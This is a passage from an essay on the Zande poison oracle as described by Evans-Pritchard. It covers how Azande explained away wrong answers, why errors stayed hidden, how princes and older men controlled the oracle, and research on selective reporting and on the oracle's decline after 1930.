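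Azande used mystical excuses far more often for the poison oracle than for the lesser oracles. Evans-Pritchard connects this difference with the oracles' authority. The rubbing board had no legal standing and nobody had to obey it, so there was no reason for custom to protect it from the charge that its operator cheated. But a man had to submit to the poison oracle, or at least act as if he believed in it.

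Two packets of poison could also give conflicting answers. Azande said that all good *benge* was the same, but that its quality depended on how carefully its owner and operator kept the taboos. A prince's poison was better guarded than a commoner's, and people considered some princes' poison more reliable than others'. In earlier times a case might go from a provincial governor's oracle to King Gbudwe's, which could overrule it. When that happened, the king's verdict stood and people took the governor's poison to be faulty.

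### When events proved the answer wrong

Many wrong answers never came to light, more because of the questions people asked than because of the excuses they made. But some did. A man might get a favourable answer about a journey, for example, and then fall ill on the road. Evans-Pritchard insists that Azande saw the contradiction as plainly as a European would. They asked what had been wrong with that particular poison, and they could point to the same causes as before. Witchcraft might have misled it, or somebody might have broken a taboo.

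Azande could also say that the answer had been correct when the man received it, because no witch was threatening his journey then, but that a witch had begun to threaten it before he left. This explanation doesn't require any fault in the poison, and it can be checked only by asking an oracle about the witch.

A failed prediction could therefore confirm several beliefs at once. It gave people another example of what witches did and another reason to keep the taboos, and they might take more care with the poison next time.

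### Spearing the moon

Azande sometimes tested their poison by asking a question whose answer they already knew. A man who suspected that his packet, old or new, had gone bad might give some to a fowl at full moon and tell the poison to kill the fowl if he was going to go up into the sky that day and pierce the moon with his two spears, and to spare it if he was not. A dead fowl meant that the poison was corrupt.

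The moon test is a sensible way to detect poison that kills every fowl, but poison too weak to kill any will always pass. To check for weak poison, Azande told the poison to kill the fowl if it was a good oracle and to spare the fowl if it was useless.

Even so, passing these tests was poor evidence that a packet could answer questions. Suppose that an ordinary packet killed 45% of fowls whatever the question, as Leeson's count suggests. It would pass the moon test 55% of the time. It would pass both tests, sparing the first bird and killing the second, about a quarter of the time. A man who had several packets and tried both tests on each would sooner or later find one that passed by chance.

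If he had kept testing that packet, he would soon have seen it fail. All five birds would survive five moon questions in a row only about 5% of the time. But he had no reason to continue. Azande tested packets they already suspected, and each test used up poison and could kill a bird.

Evans-Pritchard thought that by asking questions like this, Azande had supplied the proof against their own oracle. Someone who already doubted the oracle could have used the questions that way, but Azande used them to test a particular packet of poison. If the fowl died, the owner concluded that the packet was corrupt, because sound poison would have known he was not going to spear the moon. He could reject any number of packets this way without finding fault with the poison oracle itself.

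### Doubting one witch-doctor at a time

Azande readily questioned individual verdicts. A man was especially quick to find fault with the poison when a verdict hurt his interests. If a rubbing-board verdict went against him, or if he disliked the board's operator, he might say that the operator had cheated. Each doubter had a specific reason why that poison was wrong on that occasion, but Evans-Pritchard found nobody who thought the poison oracle itself was nonsense.

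People were most sceptical about witch-doctors, who treated the sick as well as naming suspects. In a typical cure, the witch-doctor made a small cut in the patient's skin, put a poultice on it and massaged it. When he took the poultice away, he found in it a small object, such as a piece of bone or charcoal, which he said a witch had put in the patient's body. Many Azande knew that the objects were planted and could say how. They trusted a witch-doctor more if he took precautions against this, such as rinsing his mouth, holding out his open hands for inspection and having someone else prepare the poultice.

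Evans-Pritchard learned how witch-doctors worked by paying to have a young man called Kamanga trained as one. Wheater identifies Kamanga as his Zande servant in *Module 4 author contribution*. Kamanga had great faith in witch-doctors. When people told him that witch-doctors cheated, he answered that everyone had heard this and that it explained only some of the cures. His two teachers, Badobo and Bögwözu, were rivals. Both taught him about medicinal plants, slowly and for repeated payments, but neither would teach him how to remove objects from a patient. They let him think the objects would appear once he had eaten the right medicines.

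Evans-Pritchard had promised Bögwözu ten spears, a very large fee, to train Kamanga fully. When Bögwözu said that Kamanga now knew everything, Evans-Pritchard proposed a trial on a slightly ill boy in his household. Bögwözu made the poultice and hid a bit of charcoal in it. Evans-Pritchard, who was sitting between the two men, took the poultice to pass it to Kamanga, pretended to examine it, and removed the charcoal. Kamanga massaged the boy's belly, lifted the poultice and found nothing. While he searched it for any scrap he could use, Bögwözu felt about on the ground for another piece of charcoal.

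Evans-Pritchard stopped the operation, took both men to his hut and told them what he had done. Bögwözu acted astonished, then admitted the trick. He went home the next day with two spears instead of ten.

Kamanga was badly shaken and wondered whether to give up his training. Within a day or two he had recovered and seemed more confident than before. Badobo, with nothing left to hide, now taught him the method. Kamanga was to carve a small object from a plant and keep it under his fingernail. A layman should make the poultice, and Kamanga would push the object into the poultice as he took hold of it. He could use the same object for up to three operations.

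Kamanga also learned the witch-doctors' justification for this, that the extraction was a show but the medicine was real. They put *mbiro*, a preparation of plant ash and oil, in the patient's mouth and rubbed it into the cut, and they said this cured him. Kamanga now knew that every witch-doctor he had met deceived patients, but he still believed that others somewhere had magic strong enough to find the objects and take them out.

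Laymen had a different theory, which Evans-Pritchard heard from Kisanga, an unusually intelligent man. Kisanga described how a witch-doctor ground up a bone, hid the pieces in his mouth and spat them out one by one. He said the patient got better anyway because a witch-doctor who was himself a witch knew who was causing the illness. Before the treatment he went to that witch and offered him a share of the fee to leave the patient alone. A witch-doctor who was not a witch could not make this bargain, and people would call him a fraud.

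Kisanga had seen through the trick completely, but his explanation of the cure still depended on witchcraft. Azande who criticised a witch-doctor usually reasoned similarly. They called him a fraud because his medicines were weak or he had no witchcraft in his belly, which implied that a man with strong medicines or witchcraft would be genuine.

### How doubt could support belief

Evans-Pritchard concluded that scepticism was part of the belief in witch-doctors. Nobody suppressed it, and children grew up hearing doubts as well as stories of wonderful cures. People used it to explain why a treatment had failed, so the patient went to another witch-doctor, much as a dissatisfied European changes doctors. If the patient then recovered, as most people eventually do from minor illnesses, the second witch-doctor got the credit.

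The ranking of oracles had a similar effect. A man who doubted a witch-doctor's answer could check it with the poison oracle, so he relied on *benge* each time he showed a witch-doctor to be wrong. The highest praise for a witch-doctor was that he prophesied like *benge*. Azande thought nobody could rig the poison oracle, so their distrust of people who might lie increased its standing.

The argument is plausible, but Evans-Pritchard inferred it from how the beliefs fit together. He could not compare the Azande with a similar people who had the same oracles but no tradition of doubt. His account may also make Zande society look more self-balancing than it was. Evens reports in *Witchcraft and selfcraft* that Eva Gillies, who abridged Evans-Pritchard's book, warned that functionalism had this effect. Functionalism, then common in British anthropology, explained customs by what they did to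 keep a society going, so it could easily find a use for anything, including doubt.

Evans-Pritchard thought, however, that growth in the number of witch-doctors might have reduced people's faith in them. He says that a province once had only two or three. By the 1920s a practitioner would teach as many pupils as he could get, for fees that were tiny by the old standard, and mistakes no longer had the serious consequences they once had. He had also repeatedly noticed faith in other kinds of magic declining as more people came to own them. Most of his acquaintances still believed that a few witch-doctors were honest, but they could not tell by watching a man whether he was one of them.

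## Why did so few wrong answers come to light?

Azande had to explain away the oracle's errors only when they noticed them. They could hardly miss a contradiction in a double test, because they had watched both birds. Wrong predictions were much harder to notice. Evans-Pritchard thought that people seldom had a chance to learn from experience that the oracle was wrong, partly because of the questions they asked and partly because of what they did with the answers.

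### Questions that events could not settle

Men did not ask the poison oracle about small matters or anything that depended on exact timing. For example, Evans-Pritchard wrote that nobody asked whether he would kill an antelope if he went hunting the next day. A hunter who asked this would have known by the next evening whether the answer was right, and if he had asked every week, he would soon have known how often the oracle was wrong.

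Every question in the eight-fowl session was about who was using witchcraft or magic against somebody. If the oracle wrongly cleared Basa of making X's mother ill, no later event could show it, because witchcraft left nothing to see. The seventh question, about whether Mekana's wife had anyone else to fear, came closest to a prediction. But if she had fallen ill a month later, a new witch could have been responsible.

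Evans-Pritchard did not think that Azande avoided testable questions on purpose. A man asked about what custom prescribed. When he asked about his health, he wanted to know whether a witch was threatening it now, which is different from wanting a forecast in the European sense. He was glad to get a bad answer, because he could then find the witch and ask him to blow water. Neither outcome counted against the oracle after that, since staying well meant that the water had worked and falling ill meant that the oracle had been right.

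Evans-Pritchard often saw men make no attempt to find the witch after a verdict that they would fall ill. They waited a few days and asked whether they would be healthy in the coming month, hoping that the danger had passed. He connects this with a Zande idea of time, in which a man's future was already part of his present "condition" and could change along with it. Because men asked again so soon, a new forecast often replaced a bad one before anything had happened. If the answers came by chance, the second would be favourable about half the time.

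Adultery cases are harder to explain this way, because the accused man knew whether he was guilty. If the oracle worked by chance, half of the valid verdicts on innocent men were wrong, and each of those men knew it. But a guilty man would have denied the charge too, so a denial gave other people little reason to doubt the verdict. The innocent man could decide that this poison was bad, as Azande often did when a verdict went against them, and still trust the oracle in other people's cases.

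### Warnings and reassurances

People usually obeyed the oracle's warnings. Evans-Pritchard gives the examples of a man who asked whether he would die if he built his house in a certain place, and a father who asked whether his son would die if a certain man sponsored the boy at his circumcision. If the answer was yes, the man built elsewhere and the father chose another sponsor, so neither learned whether the warning was right.

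A reassuring answer could turn out wrong, but it usually came true because it predicted something that was likely anyway. A man might be told that the girl he wanted to marry would not die in the next few years, or that his eleusine would do well on a particular plot. A young wife would probably live that long, and eleusine is a hardy crop.

An invented example shows how many wrong answers this could hide. Suppose that 100 men each want to build on a new site, that each has a 2% risk of dying there in the next few years, and that the oracle's answers are pure chance. Fifty men get a warning and build somewhere else. The other fifty are reassured and go ahead. One of them dies, and the other 49 survive, as the oracle predicted.

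| Answer | Men | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that anyone could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 50 | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| Reassurance | 50 | 49 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the 100 answers were wrong, but 49 of the 50 errors were needless warnings, and nobody could tell which warnings were needless. If the risk was the same elsewhere, about 49 of the 50 men who moved would also have survived. Some of them may even have felt that the oracle had saved them.

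Among the men who stayed, the share who saw the oracle confirmed was the share who would have been safe anyway, so the oracle would look reliable only when disasters were rare. At a risk of 20%, ten of the fifty would have died, leaving their neighbours with ten wrong answers to explain. The screening must therefore have worked better for questions about houses and marriages than for questions about everyday illness.

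To expose the oracle, someone would have had to compare men who built despite a warning with men who built after a reassuring answer. If the answers were random, both groups would have died at the same rate. But probably few men were willing to ignore a warning that they would die.

The example may also explain why Evans-Pritchard had no trouble running his own household by the oracle. When most of the options would turn out reasonably well, picking one at random does little visible harm.

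The one death in the example was the only error that could have cast doubt on the oracle. But Azande responded to a death by asking which witch had caused it, and the way they answered also hid the oracle's mistakes.

### Finding the witch after he had died

When somebody died, his kin made vengeance magic to kill the witch responsible. They could have asked the oracle for the witch's name and then made magic against him. Instead, they did this in the opposite order:

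1. The kin made magic against the witch without knowing who he was.
2. They waited until somebody in the neighbourhood died.
3. They asked the poison oracle whether this person was the victim of their magic.
4. If the answer was yes, they had their vengeance. If it was no, they went on waiting.

Azande said that as the medicine cooked, its soul rose with the smoke and looked for the witch from above.

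Evans-Pritchard saw that this order protected both the magic and the oracle. If the oracle had named a living neighbour first, he would probably have survived, and the kin would have had to admit that either the name was wrong or the magic had failed. Because they asked only about people who had already died, this could not happen. Azande used the same order against unknown thieves.

The procedure was also almost certain to succeed in the end. If the verdicts were random, each death the kin asked about had an even chance of getting a yes. On average they would need to ask about two deaths, and about 97% of families would get a yes by the fifth. Azande did think that vengeance magic very rarely failed. They saw that people were always dying and that kin always sought vengeance, and they used the oracle to connect the two.

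But the supposed witch's family believed that a witch had killed him, and they began vengeance magic of their own. If the families of a district had compared their results, they would have found that the same man was counted as both a guilty witch and a witch's innocent victim. Evans-Pritchard says that they did not. Each group of kin acted without knowing what the others had done, and people did not discuss their experiences of ritual.

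The evidence that magic killed thieves was even looser, because nobody had to match a death to a theft. When Evans-Pritchard asked for proof, Azande told him, roughly, that there had been many thefts that year and also many deaths from dysentery, so dysentery had apparently settled many debts.

### Twenty-two reasons

Later in the book, Evans-Pritchard lists 22 reasons why Azande did not see that their magic was useless. The reasons overlap and he does not rank them, but they fall into six groups, most of which also apply to the poison oracle.

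| Group | Evans-Pritchard's reasons | Do they apply to the oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Events could not easily contradict magic | People used it mainly against unseen powers; they made it before they knew the culprit; their beliefs about it were vague | Mostly |
| The result was likely anyway | Deaths and successful hunts did follow the rites; people made magic for things that normally happen; they claimed only that it improved their chances; they combined it with practical work | Partly |
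| Failures stayed separate | People did not generalise from one failed medicine; conflicting beliefs came up in different situations; families did not compare results | Yes |
| Other beliefs absorbed the failures | Witchcraft, oracles and magic supported each other; people doubted only particular medicines and magicians; mystical notions explained failures in advance | Yes |
| Custom and other people's word outweighed experience | Azande grew up with these beliefs; one man's experience counted for little; kin had a duty to make vengeance magic; political authority backed it; stories of magic were always going round; successful men got a name as magicians; many medicines came from foreigners, who supposedly knew more | Mostly |
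| Nobody tested magic | Azande did not know the real causes of things such as disease; they did not experiment with their medicines | Partly |

Some of these reasons are stronger for magic than for the oracle. Azande admitted that a rite might not work, and they did not claim that a man needed one to succeed. He could catch plenty of termites without medicine. They expected much more of the poison oracle. Magic also got credit for the results of practical work. A prince who wanted followers used medicines but also gave people food, which probably attracted them. The oracle had no such help in giving correct answers. Like magic, though, it benefited when the promised result was likely anyway, and most of its reassurances came true.

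Vagueness protected the oracle less than it protected magic, because a question about Bamina's death had a plain yes or no answer, even if Azande had no clear idea how the poison revealed it. The oracle's standing also did not depend on skilled operators or foreign experts, since boys often gave the poison and other Azande supplied it.

Lack of testing is only a partial explanation, because Azande did test packets of poison, for example with the question about spearing the moon. They could not test some kinds of magic, however. A traveller might put a stone in a tree to delay the sunset, but without a clock he could not tell that the sun had set at its usual time.

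An especially important reason was that the beliefs supported each other. Azande took a death as proof of witchcraft and used magic to avenge it. The poison oracle proved to them that the magic had worked, and the king's oracle, which nobody questioned, could prove that the poison oracle was right. Because Azande checked each belief against another belief, they never tested any of them against an event that could have contradicted it.

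Evans-Pritchard inferred these reasons from living with Azande and had no way to measure how much each one mattered. Two of them seem to conflict, since he says that people did not discuss their experiences of ritual but also that stories about what magic had achieved always circulated. Both could be true if Azande talked about successes and kept quiet about failures. He did not count what people told each other, but later researchers have studied such selective reporting elsewhere.

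### Failures that people kept to themselves

In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) used a computer simulation to study how people come to overrate divination. Each simulated person estimates how often a technique works as α/(α + β), where α is the weight of the evidence in favour and β the weight of the evidence against. Everyone starts with an initial belief, then learns from other people's reports and behaviour and from personal experience. People use the technique when the benefit they expect is greater than what they give up to use it, and the next generation learns from them.

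In the main simulations, the technique worked 10% of the time. When people reported successes and failures equally, the average estimate ended fairly close to that figure. It was further off when they left out 30% of the failures, and further still at 60%. Out of 100 attempts, 10 succeed and 90 fail. If people keep quiet about 60% of the failures, others hear of 10 successes and 36 failures, so the technique seems to work 22% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a yes-or-no oracle that is right half the time would seem to be right 71% of the time.

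Both under-reporting and a strong initial belief in the technique caused error. When people started with that belief, the average estimate reached 34% even though they reported every failure. Experience never removed the belief, because each new generation started with it again.

People also misread each other's behaviour. If a consultation costs little compared with its possible benefit, even a doubter will try it, and others may take him for a believer. A Zande neighbour could reasonably have concluded that even Evans-Pritchard trusted *benge*. In the simulation, this effect depended on the cost. When a technique seemed hardly worth its cost, few people used it, and others took that as evidence against it.

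The 10% success rate was an assumption, and the simulated people could always see whether the technique had worked. A Zande who obeyed a warning could not see whether it had been right, so he had no failure to report or conceal. The simulation therefore leaves out the largest group of hidden errors in the building example.

Hong and Henrich also asked 47 Yi adults in south-west China how often divination or magic worked. The average answer was 64%, which does not suggest blind faith, and only 9% said that it never worked. People may have sounded more sceptical than they were because the interviewer was an outsider from the United States. *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, based on Hong and Henrich's later fieldwork among the Nuosu, a Yi people, describes sceptical clients who cared about accuracy and diviners who tried to show that they were honest. Clients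 who want accurate answers can still overestimate how often they get them.

Predictions of a baby's sex make the distortion easier to measure, because a guess is right about half the time. *The psychology and social dynamics of fetal sex prognostication in China* (Hong and Zinin, 2023) collects 114 such predictions from Chinese historical texts, most of them based on dreams. In the histories, encyclopedias and local records, over 90% of the predictions were correct. If these were guesses and writers only left out failures, they must have omitted about nine failures in ten. They probably also invented some successes, since a correct prophecy made a good opening for a great man's biography. But when Hong asked Nuosu villagers, who were not writing history, to recall such predictions, about 90% of those were correct too.

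The Chinese scholar Lü Zuqian, who died in 1181, had noticed the problem centuries earlier. He discussed the remarkable divinations in a chronicle that covered 222 years. He reckoned that people must have made tens of thousands of divinations in that time, but the chronicle had only a few dozen, and he thought nobody had passed on the failures.

Even a complete record might not have persuaded everyone. Hong and Zinin mention unpublished work by Hong in which many people, some of them well educated, thought that a diviner who got a baby's sex right half the time was doing well. They believed that random guessing would do considerably worse.

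### Diets, fertility pills and dead patients

The same thing happens with medical treatments, for which clinical trials give a better estimate of the truth. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with trials of the diet. After about six months, 93% of the reviewers who gave figures reported losing at least 10 kg, compared with 27% of the people in a trial. The gap was similar in reviews from every period between 1996 and 2012, so a burst of fake reviews is unlikely to explain it. More probably, people who had lost little weight did not write reviews.

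Reviews of herbal and vitamin pills sold as fertility treatments showed a similar pattern. About 53% of reviewers who had taken the pills for roughly one menstrual cycle reported a pregnancy, compared with 38% of women in the first cycle of a German study, even though the reviewers were more likely to have had trouble conceiving. By the third cycle the difference was too small to rule out chance.

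Reporting bias also makes conventional products look more effective than they are. De Barra (2017), in *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, found that reviewers of Benecol, a cholesterol-lowering product, reported an average fall of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 mg/dl in trials.

De Barra and colleagues proved mathematically that this bias can give a worse treatment the better reputation, because some treatments gain more from it than others. Suppose two treatments each cure three patients out of four. The first also improves the fourth patient's condition from serious to moderate, and he tells people that he is not much better. The second leaves the fourth patient seriously ill, and he tells nobody. Other people hear of three cures out of four for the first treatment and three out of three for the second.

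A failure can be even harder to notice when it kills the person who would have reported it. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting may have looked effective partly because it killed the weakest patients, so the former patients doctors still saw were fairly healthy. The man who died on his new building site likewise could not complain about the oracle, which left only the 49 survivors, who could all recommend it.

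Useless practices can also last for reasons other than selective reporting. In an experiment in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, people kept using ineffective solutions because a visual similarity made them appealing. The paper also points out that most experiments on how cultures improve their techniques give people immediate and accurate results, which real life often does not.

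### Why private doubts did not add up

Some Azande must have noticed errors that they could not fully explain. Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, argues that each failure of a ritual probably weakens people's belief slightly, even if they have an excuse for it. He asks why these small doubts do not build up over the generations until people give up the ritual. Part of his answer is that people forget failures or do not mention them, and that they assume neighbours who still take part are convinced, when some may have private doubts too. Hong proposes experiments that could test this theory.

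He also stresses that traditional societies often lacked written records in which failures could accumulate. That was true of the Azande, but writing alone would probably not have been enough. Chinese scholars recorded predictions for centuries, and their books made guesses look more than 90% accurate. Thousands of Amazon reviews exaggerate what a diet can do. A clinical trial gives a better answer because the researchers list the patients before anyone knows the results, then try to find out what happened to all of them. For the oracle, somebody would have had to write down each question and answer at the time and check later what had happened, including to the men who had ignored a warning.

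## Who controlled the oracle, and who gained from trust in it?

A man who disliked a verdict about his own health could decide that the poison was bad and ask again another day. He could not do this with a verdict from his prince's oracle, which had the force of law. Before the British conquest, such a verdict could lead to him paying compensation for a death or, rarely, being killed. Evans-Pritchard thought this royal backing was one reason why nobody seriously challenged the poison oracle. This backing also meant that some Azande gained much more from the oracle than others.

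### The prince's court

According to Evans-Pritchard, the poison oracle in the old courts served most of the functions that evidence, witnesses, judge and jury serve in an English trial. Most cases concerned witchcraft or adultery.

A witchcraft case began with a death, because Azande regarded every death as a killing. The dead person's kin used their own oracle to find the witch, then took the name to the prince, who consulted his. If his oracle confirmed the name, the witch had to pay an amount fixed by custom. The court did not examine what the accused had done, because witchcraft involved no visible act. If both oracles answered by chance, the prince's would have confirmed about half the names that reached it, and each confirmation would have looked like two oracles independently identifying the same man.

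Adultery could at least be witnessed, but a husband was unlikely to catch the couple. Even if his wife confessed, the man she named could deny it. The husband therefore relied mainly on his oracle, and the court asked for no other proof. The accused man usually asked for a test, which Azande called *ngbu*, rather than arguing that the evidence against him was weak. The prince told him to choose a man of good standing who served at court. This man put the question to his own poison oracle in the prince's name, and the oracle's answer settled the case.

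If the accused thought the elder had not carried out the test properly, he could appeal to the king. When the king's oracle declared him innocent, the king sent for the elder, called him a cheat and a liar, and barred him from official consultations.

The test gave accused men some protection, because a husband could not convict anyone with only his own poison. But if the birds died by chance, it was as likely to clear a guilty lover as an innocent man. Both husbands and accused men still preferred it to the British procedure. Husbands seldom had proof that a government court would accept. Accused men complained that such a court could convict them on a woman's word and would not let them appeal to the oracle. Zande princes presided over the new native courts, but they applied the imported rules mechanically, without believing in them.

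Two or three official operators looked after a prince's poison, and they seem to have avoided the meat of light-coloured animals as well as the usual forbidden foods. Azande thought that if one of them broke a taboo, the court might convict the innocent and acquit the guilty. The man who questioned the oracle for the prince had even more power. He handled many lawsuits and vengeance tests alone, so he could ruin people by reporting false verdicts. He also had to keep what he learned secret, because princes considered no offence more serious than revealing the royal oracle's answers.

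These arrangements weaken Evans-Pritchard's argument that cheating was unlikely. At an ordinary session, men with a stake in the result watched the birds, but at court people often had to take one official's word for it. Evans-Pritchard arrived too late to see the old royal procedure, so it is hard to know how often those officials lied.

### Nothing above the king's oracle

Azande judged a prince's oracle partly by later events and partly by whether the king's oracle agreed with it. When the two disagreed, they blamed the lower-ranking oracle. Suppose that 100 people appealed to the king and that both oracles answered at random. The king's oracle would overturn about 50 verdicts, and everyone would count these as errors by the lower-ranking oracles. The king's oracle would therefore have a perfect record whatever answers it gave, and Azande could treat its agreement with another oracle as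 evidence that the other oracle worked.

The Azande had one way to check a charge of witchcraft without poison. They believed witchcraft was a substance in the belly, so they could open a dead man's body and look for it. A victim's kin sometimes killed an accused man on the strength of their own oracle, without waiting for the king's oracle to confirm the verdict. If his relatives could then show that his belly contained no witchcraft, they could claim compensation in the king's court.

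An autopsy could discredit a private oracle but not a royal one, because nobody was allowed to open the body of a man the prince had executed. A man who paid compensation had no way to clear himself either.

All of Evans-Pritchard's informants said that King Gbudwe discouraged autopsies. Evans-Pritchard thought that the custom was probably old, had died out as the ruling Avongara gained power, and had come back after the European conquest. This would make sense if the rulers disliked having a rival to their oracle, but he admitted that the facts about earlier autopsies were obscure. Autopsies were also a poor test of guilt if, as he suspected, the witchcraft substance that people looked for was really part of the small intestine, because the result then depended on the dead person's digestion.

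Secrecy also protected the princes' verdicts. By the 1920s, kin who thought their vengeance magic had killed a witch needed the prince's oracle to confirm it before they could end their mourning. They kept the supposed witch's name secret, so neighbours did not notice that his own kin considered him a victim of witchcraft and were avenging him. The prince knew, because both families had to come to him.

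When Evans-Pritchard asked about this contradiction, people usually told him that a prince who knew a man had died for his own witchcraft would refuse to let the family avenge him. Some princes said they did refuse. Evans-Pritchard thought they were lying but could not be sure, since a family in that position would hide its shame by pretending to take vengeance. When he asked Prince Gangura how one death could have both causes, Gangura smiled and admitted that the present system was not perfect.

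British rule made the contradiction much worse by leaving families with only magic, which required a new death every time. When witches still paid compensation, the payment closed the case and there was no second death to explain.

A few Azande told Evans-Pritchard privately that they doubted the honesty of the princes who controlled the oracles. But the princes seem to have believed in the oracles themselves. They constantly asked the poison who was bewitching them, and they were especially afraid of their wives.

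### Who could accuse whom

In his 1935 paper, Evans-Pritchard wrote that the chiefs' power rested largely on their control of the oracles, because only an oracle could identify the witch behind a death. The chiefs' own noble family, the Avongara, was safe from accusation. A son inherited witchcraft from his father, so anyone who accused a prince's son would in effect have called the king a witch. Some Azande privately thought that there were witches among the nobles, but the nobles had a clean record because people had never asked the oracle about them in the past and still rarely did in the 1920s.

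Rich and powerful commoners had less protection. Ordinary men did not dare to ask the oracle about them, but a prince might accuse one for reasons of his own or because another important commoner had died. A prince could presumably have used such an accusation against a subject who was becoming too influential.

Among ordinary people, older men gained the most. A young man usually had no poison or fowls, so his father or uncle had to ask the oracle for him whether he was in danger. Older men could also ask the oracle about him and accuse him of adultery. Evans-Pritchard considered their control of the poison one of the main sources of their prestige.

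Women had even less access to the oracle and were not supposed to mention it at all. A man going to consult it told his wife he was going to look at his gardens. She knew what he meant and said nothing. Men told Evans-Pritchard that women feared only the oracle, since a wife could hide a lover from her husband but not from the poison. They also said that a woman who found poison in the bush would urinate on it to destroy its power. One man carried the leaves he had used at a session some way into the bush to throw them away, so that women would not find and pollute them. These stories are better evidence of what men feared than of what women thought, because few women talked freely to Evans-Pritchard.

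The ban on women also affected who was found guilty. Husbands often asked whether one of their wives was bewitching them, but Evans-Pritchard never heard of anyone accusing a man of bewitching his wife. Azande said that no man would do this, because he would lose most if she died. Evans-Pritchard thought another reason was that a sick wife normally relied on her husband to consult the oracle, and he would not put his own name to it. She could ask her brother instead, but he was unlikely to name his brother-in-law. Even if the poison killed birds regardless of the name, the oracle would therefore have found only wives guilty, never husbands.

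A husband could also use the oracle to get his way at home. He could not easily forbid his wife to visit her parents, but if he said the oracles advised against the trip, her family could hardly object. Evans-Pritchard had no doubt that men used every loophole the oracle gave them. For example, they liked to get a favourable answer from the first test and then put off the second for as long as possible. He did not regard this as cheating, because they stayed within the rules and still believed in the oracle.

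People who gain from a belief do not necessarily hold it for that reason. Older men spent their own fowls and poison on questions about their own health, which would have made little sense if they had seen the oracle only as a way to control others. But their control of the oracle affected who could discover that it was wrong. A faithful wife knew that a verdict of adultery against her was false, but she could not test the poison. A young man could test it only with an older man's help. The men with enough fowls and poison to test it repeatedly were also the ones who gained most from the oracle.

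### Did the oracle need a king?

Evans-Pritchard doubted that the oracle could have kept its prestige in a democratic community. In a dispute, each side could have produced a favourable verdict from its own poison, and nobody could have said which was right. The king's oracle prevented this because its verdict was final. He concluded that the poison oracle's authority in lawsuits was mainly the king's.

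British rule provided a rough test of this idea. The government courts stopped accepting the oracle's verdicts, but Leeson describes private use as essentially unaffected by colonisation. It continued even though the law forbade Azande in the Sudan, under threat of stiff penalties, to travel to the Belgian Congo for poison. People were going to more trouble for verdicts that could no longer win them compensation, so they must have wanted the answers for their own sake.

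The test was short, however. Gbudwe had been dead for about 21 years when Evans-Pritchard arrived and about 25 when he finished, so a man of forty had grown up under the king. Royal authority had also shrunk rather than disappeared. Gbudwe's sons still held courts that made some use of the poison oracle, and families still needed a prince's oracle to confirm their vengeance. The belief had not yet been tested in a generation that had never known powerful princes.

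Private sessions are also weak evidence about lawsuits, which Evans-Pritchard mainly had in mind. A man asking about his own health faces no opponent with a rival packet of poison, as he would in an adultery case. People continued to trust the oracle in their private affairs after 1905 without the law's support, but this does not show that two hostile families would have continued to accept its verdicts without a prince to decide between them.

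Evans-Pritchard also thought it was useless to argue against African beliefs in witchcraft, because people do not easily give up beliefs that they have to act on every day. He expected little change until the institutions connected with the belief had decayed or stopped affecting people, as they had for children who grew up at mission stations and did not return to their people's way of life. In the years after 1930, the Azande's institutions changed much more than they had before.

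### The oracle after 1930

*Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)* (Braak, 2024) covers both the history of these changes and recent Zande belief. In the 1940s the colonial administration launched the Zande Scheme, an ambitious cotton-growing plan. It forced some 200,000 people in Western Equatoria, now the main Zande area of South Sudan, to move into small villages laid out on a grid. Azande disliked living close together, partly because they thought witchcraft worked only at short range.

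Braak quotes Reining's *The Zande scheme* (1966) on the confusion of the early 1950s, when neither chiefs nor commoners felt they had any control over the people who influenced them politically. Civil war broke out in the south in 1955, the year before Sudan became independent, and lasted until 1972. A second ran from 1983 to 2005.

Some Azande were still using the poison oracle between those wars. André Singer, a former student of Evans-Pritchard, and the anthropologist John Ryle made the television documentary *Witchcraft Among the Azande* (RAI Film, 1982). Singer wanted to see how accurate his teacher's account was and what had changed. People gave *benge* to young chickens, and a chief's court used it to judge other evidence. Half a century earlier, Evans-Pritchard had described the British courts' refusal to accept it.

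The people in the film were Christians in an area with a strong Catholic influence, but they said the church could not answer many of their questions. Older people complained that their children were abandoning traditional values, and seemed to blame the government more than the church. The film cannot show how common such courts were, or whether this one had kept the oracle throughout colonial rule or gone back to it later. It does show that the British had not permanently ended the oracle's legal use.

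The belief at the centre of Evans-Pritchard's book had gone by the time Braak did fieldwork in Western Equatoria in 2014 and 2015. He never came across an accusation of *mangu*, the inherited witchcraft that Azande had once blamed for almost every death, either there or in later interviews with Zande refugees in Uganda. A South Sudanese Zande with a keen interest in the subject had never heard of a case. The nearest thing Braak found was the "bad heart", ill will that can hurt someone without any ritual, much like the evil eye elsewhere.

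Braak had gone to study courts, not witchcraft, and he spent only three months in Yambio, the main town. He never saw a witch-doctor there. When he asked to interview a well-known medicine man, the spirits supposedly refused. He was staying with the Catholic church and thinks people assumed he would disapprove, so some may have kept things from him. But they talked constantly about other kinds of harmful magic, so it is unlikely that they hid only *mangu*.

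The film describes belief in inherited witchcraft as still strong, so belief in *mangu* probably disappeared in little more than a generation. This fits Evans-Pritchard's expectation that the belief would last only as long as its institutions, but it does not show which institution mattered, because the Azande had lost their independent kings and had also been through resettlement, war, exile and conversion to Christianity. Braak suggests that fashions in magic may simply change, as they do in music.

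Divination continued in another form. People now mostly fear *ngua*, "medicine", which can heal, protect or kill. A client can ask a medicine man whether somebody has used *ngua* against him and who it was, which is very close to what his great-grandfather asked the poison oracle. But the client has to trust the medicine man, whereas the poison oracle owed much of its standing to the belief that nobody could rig it.

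Chiefs' customary courts still hear these cases. Often the suspect himself brings the case because he fears that the victim's family will attack him and hopes that the court will clear him in public, much as an accused adulterer once hoped to clear himself with a test before the prince. Customary courts that punish people for witchcraft clash with the state's judges and with United Nations officials, who regard the convicted as victims of human rights abuses.

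Braak describes one case that reached the High Court in Yambio. A man had died in a traffic accident in Juba, the capital, and another man in Nzara, some 400 kilometres away, confessed to causing the death with his medicine. The judge acquitted him for lack of evidence but seems to have kept wondering whether the man was guilty.

On 9 February 2022, the anniversary of Gbudwe's death, the Azande of South Sudan restored their kingdom.

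### A way to end quarrels?

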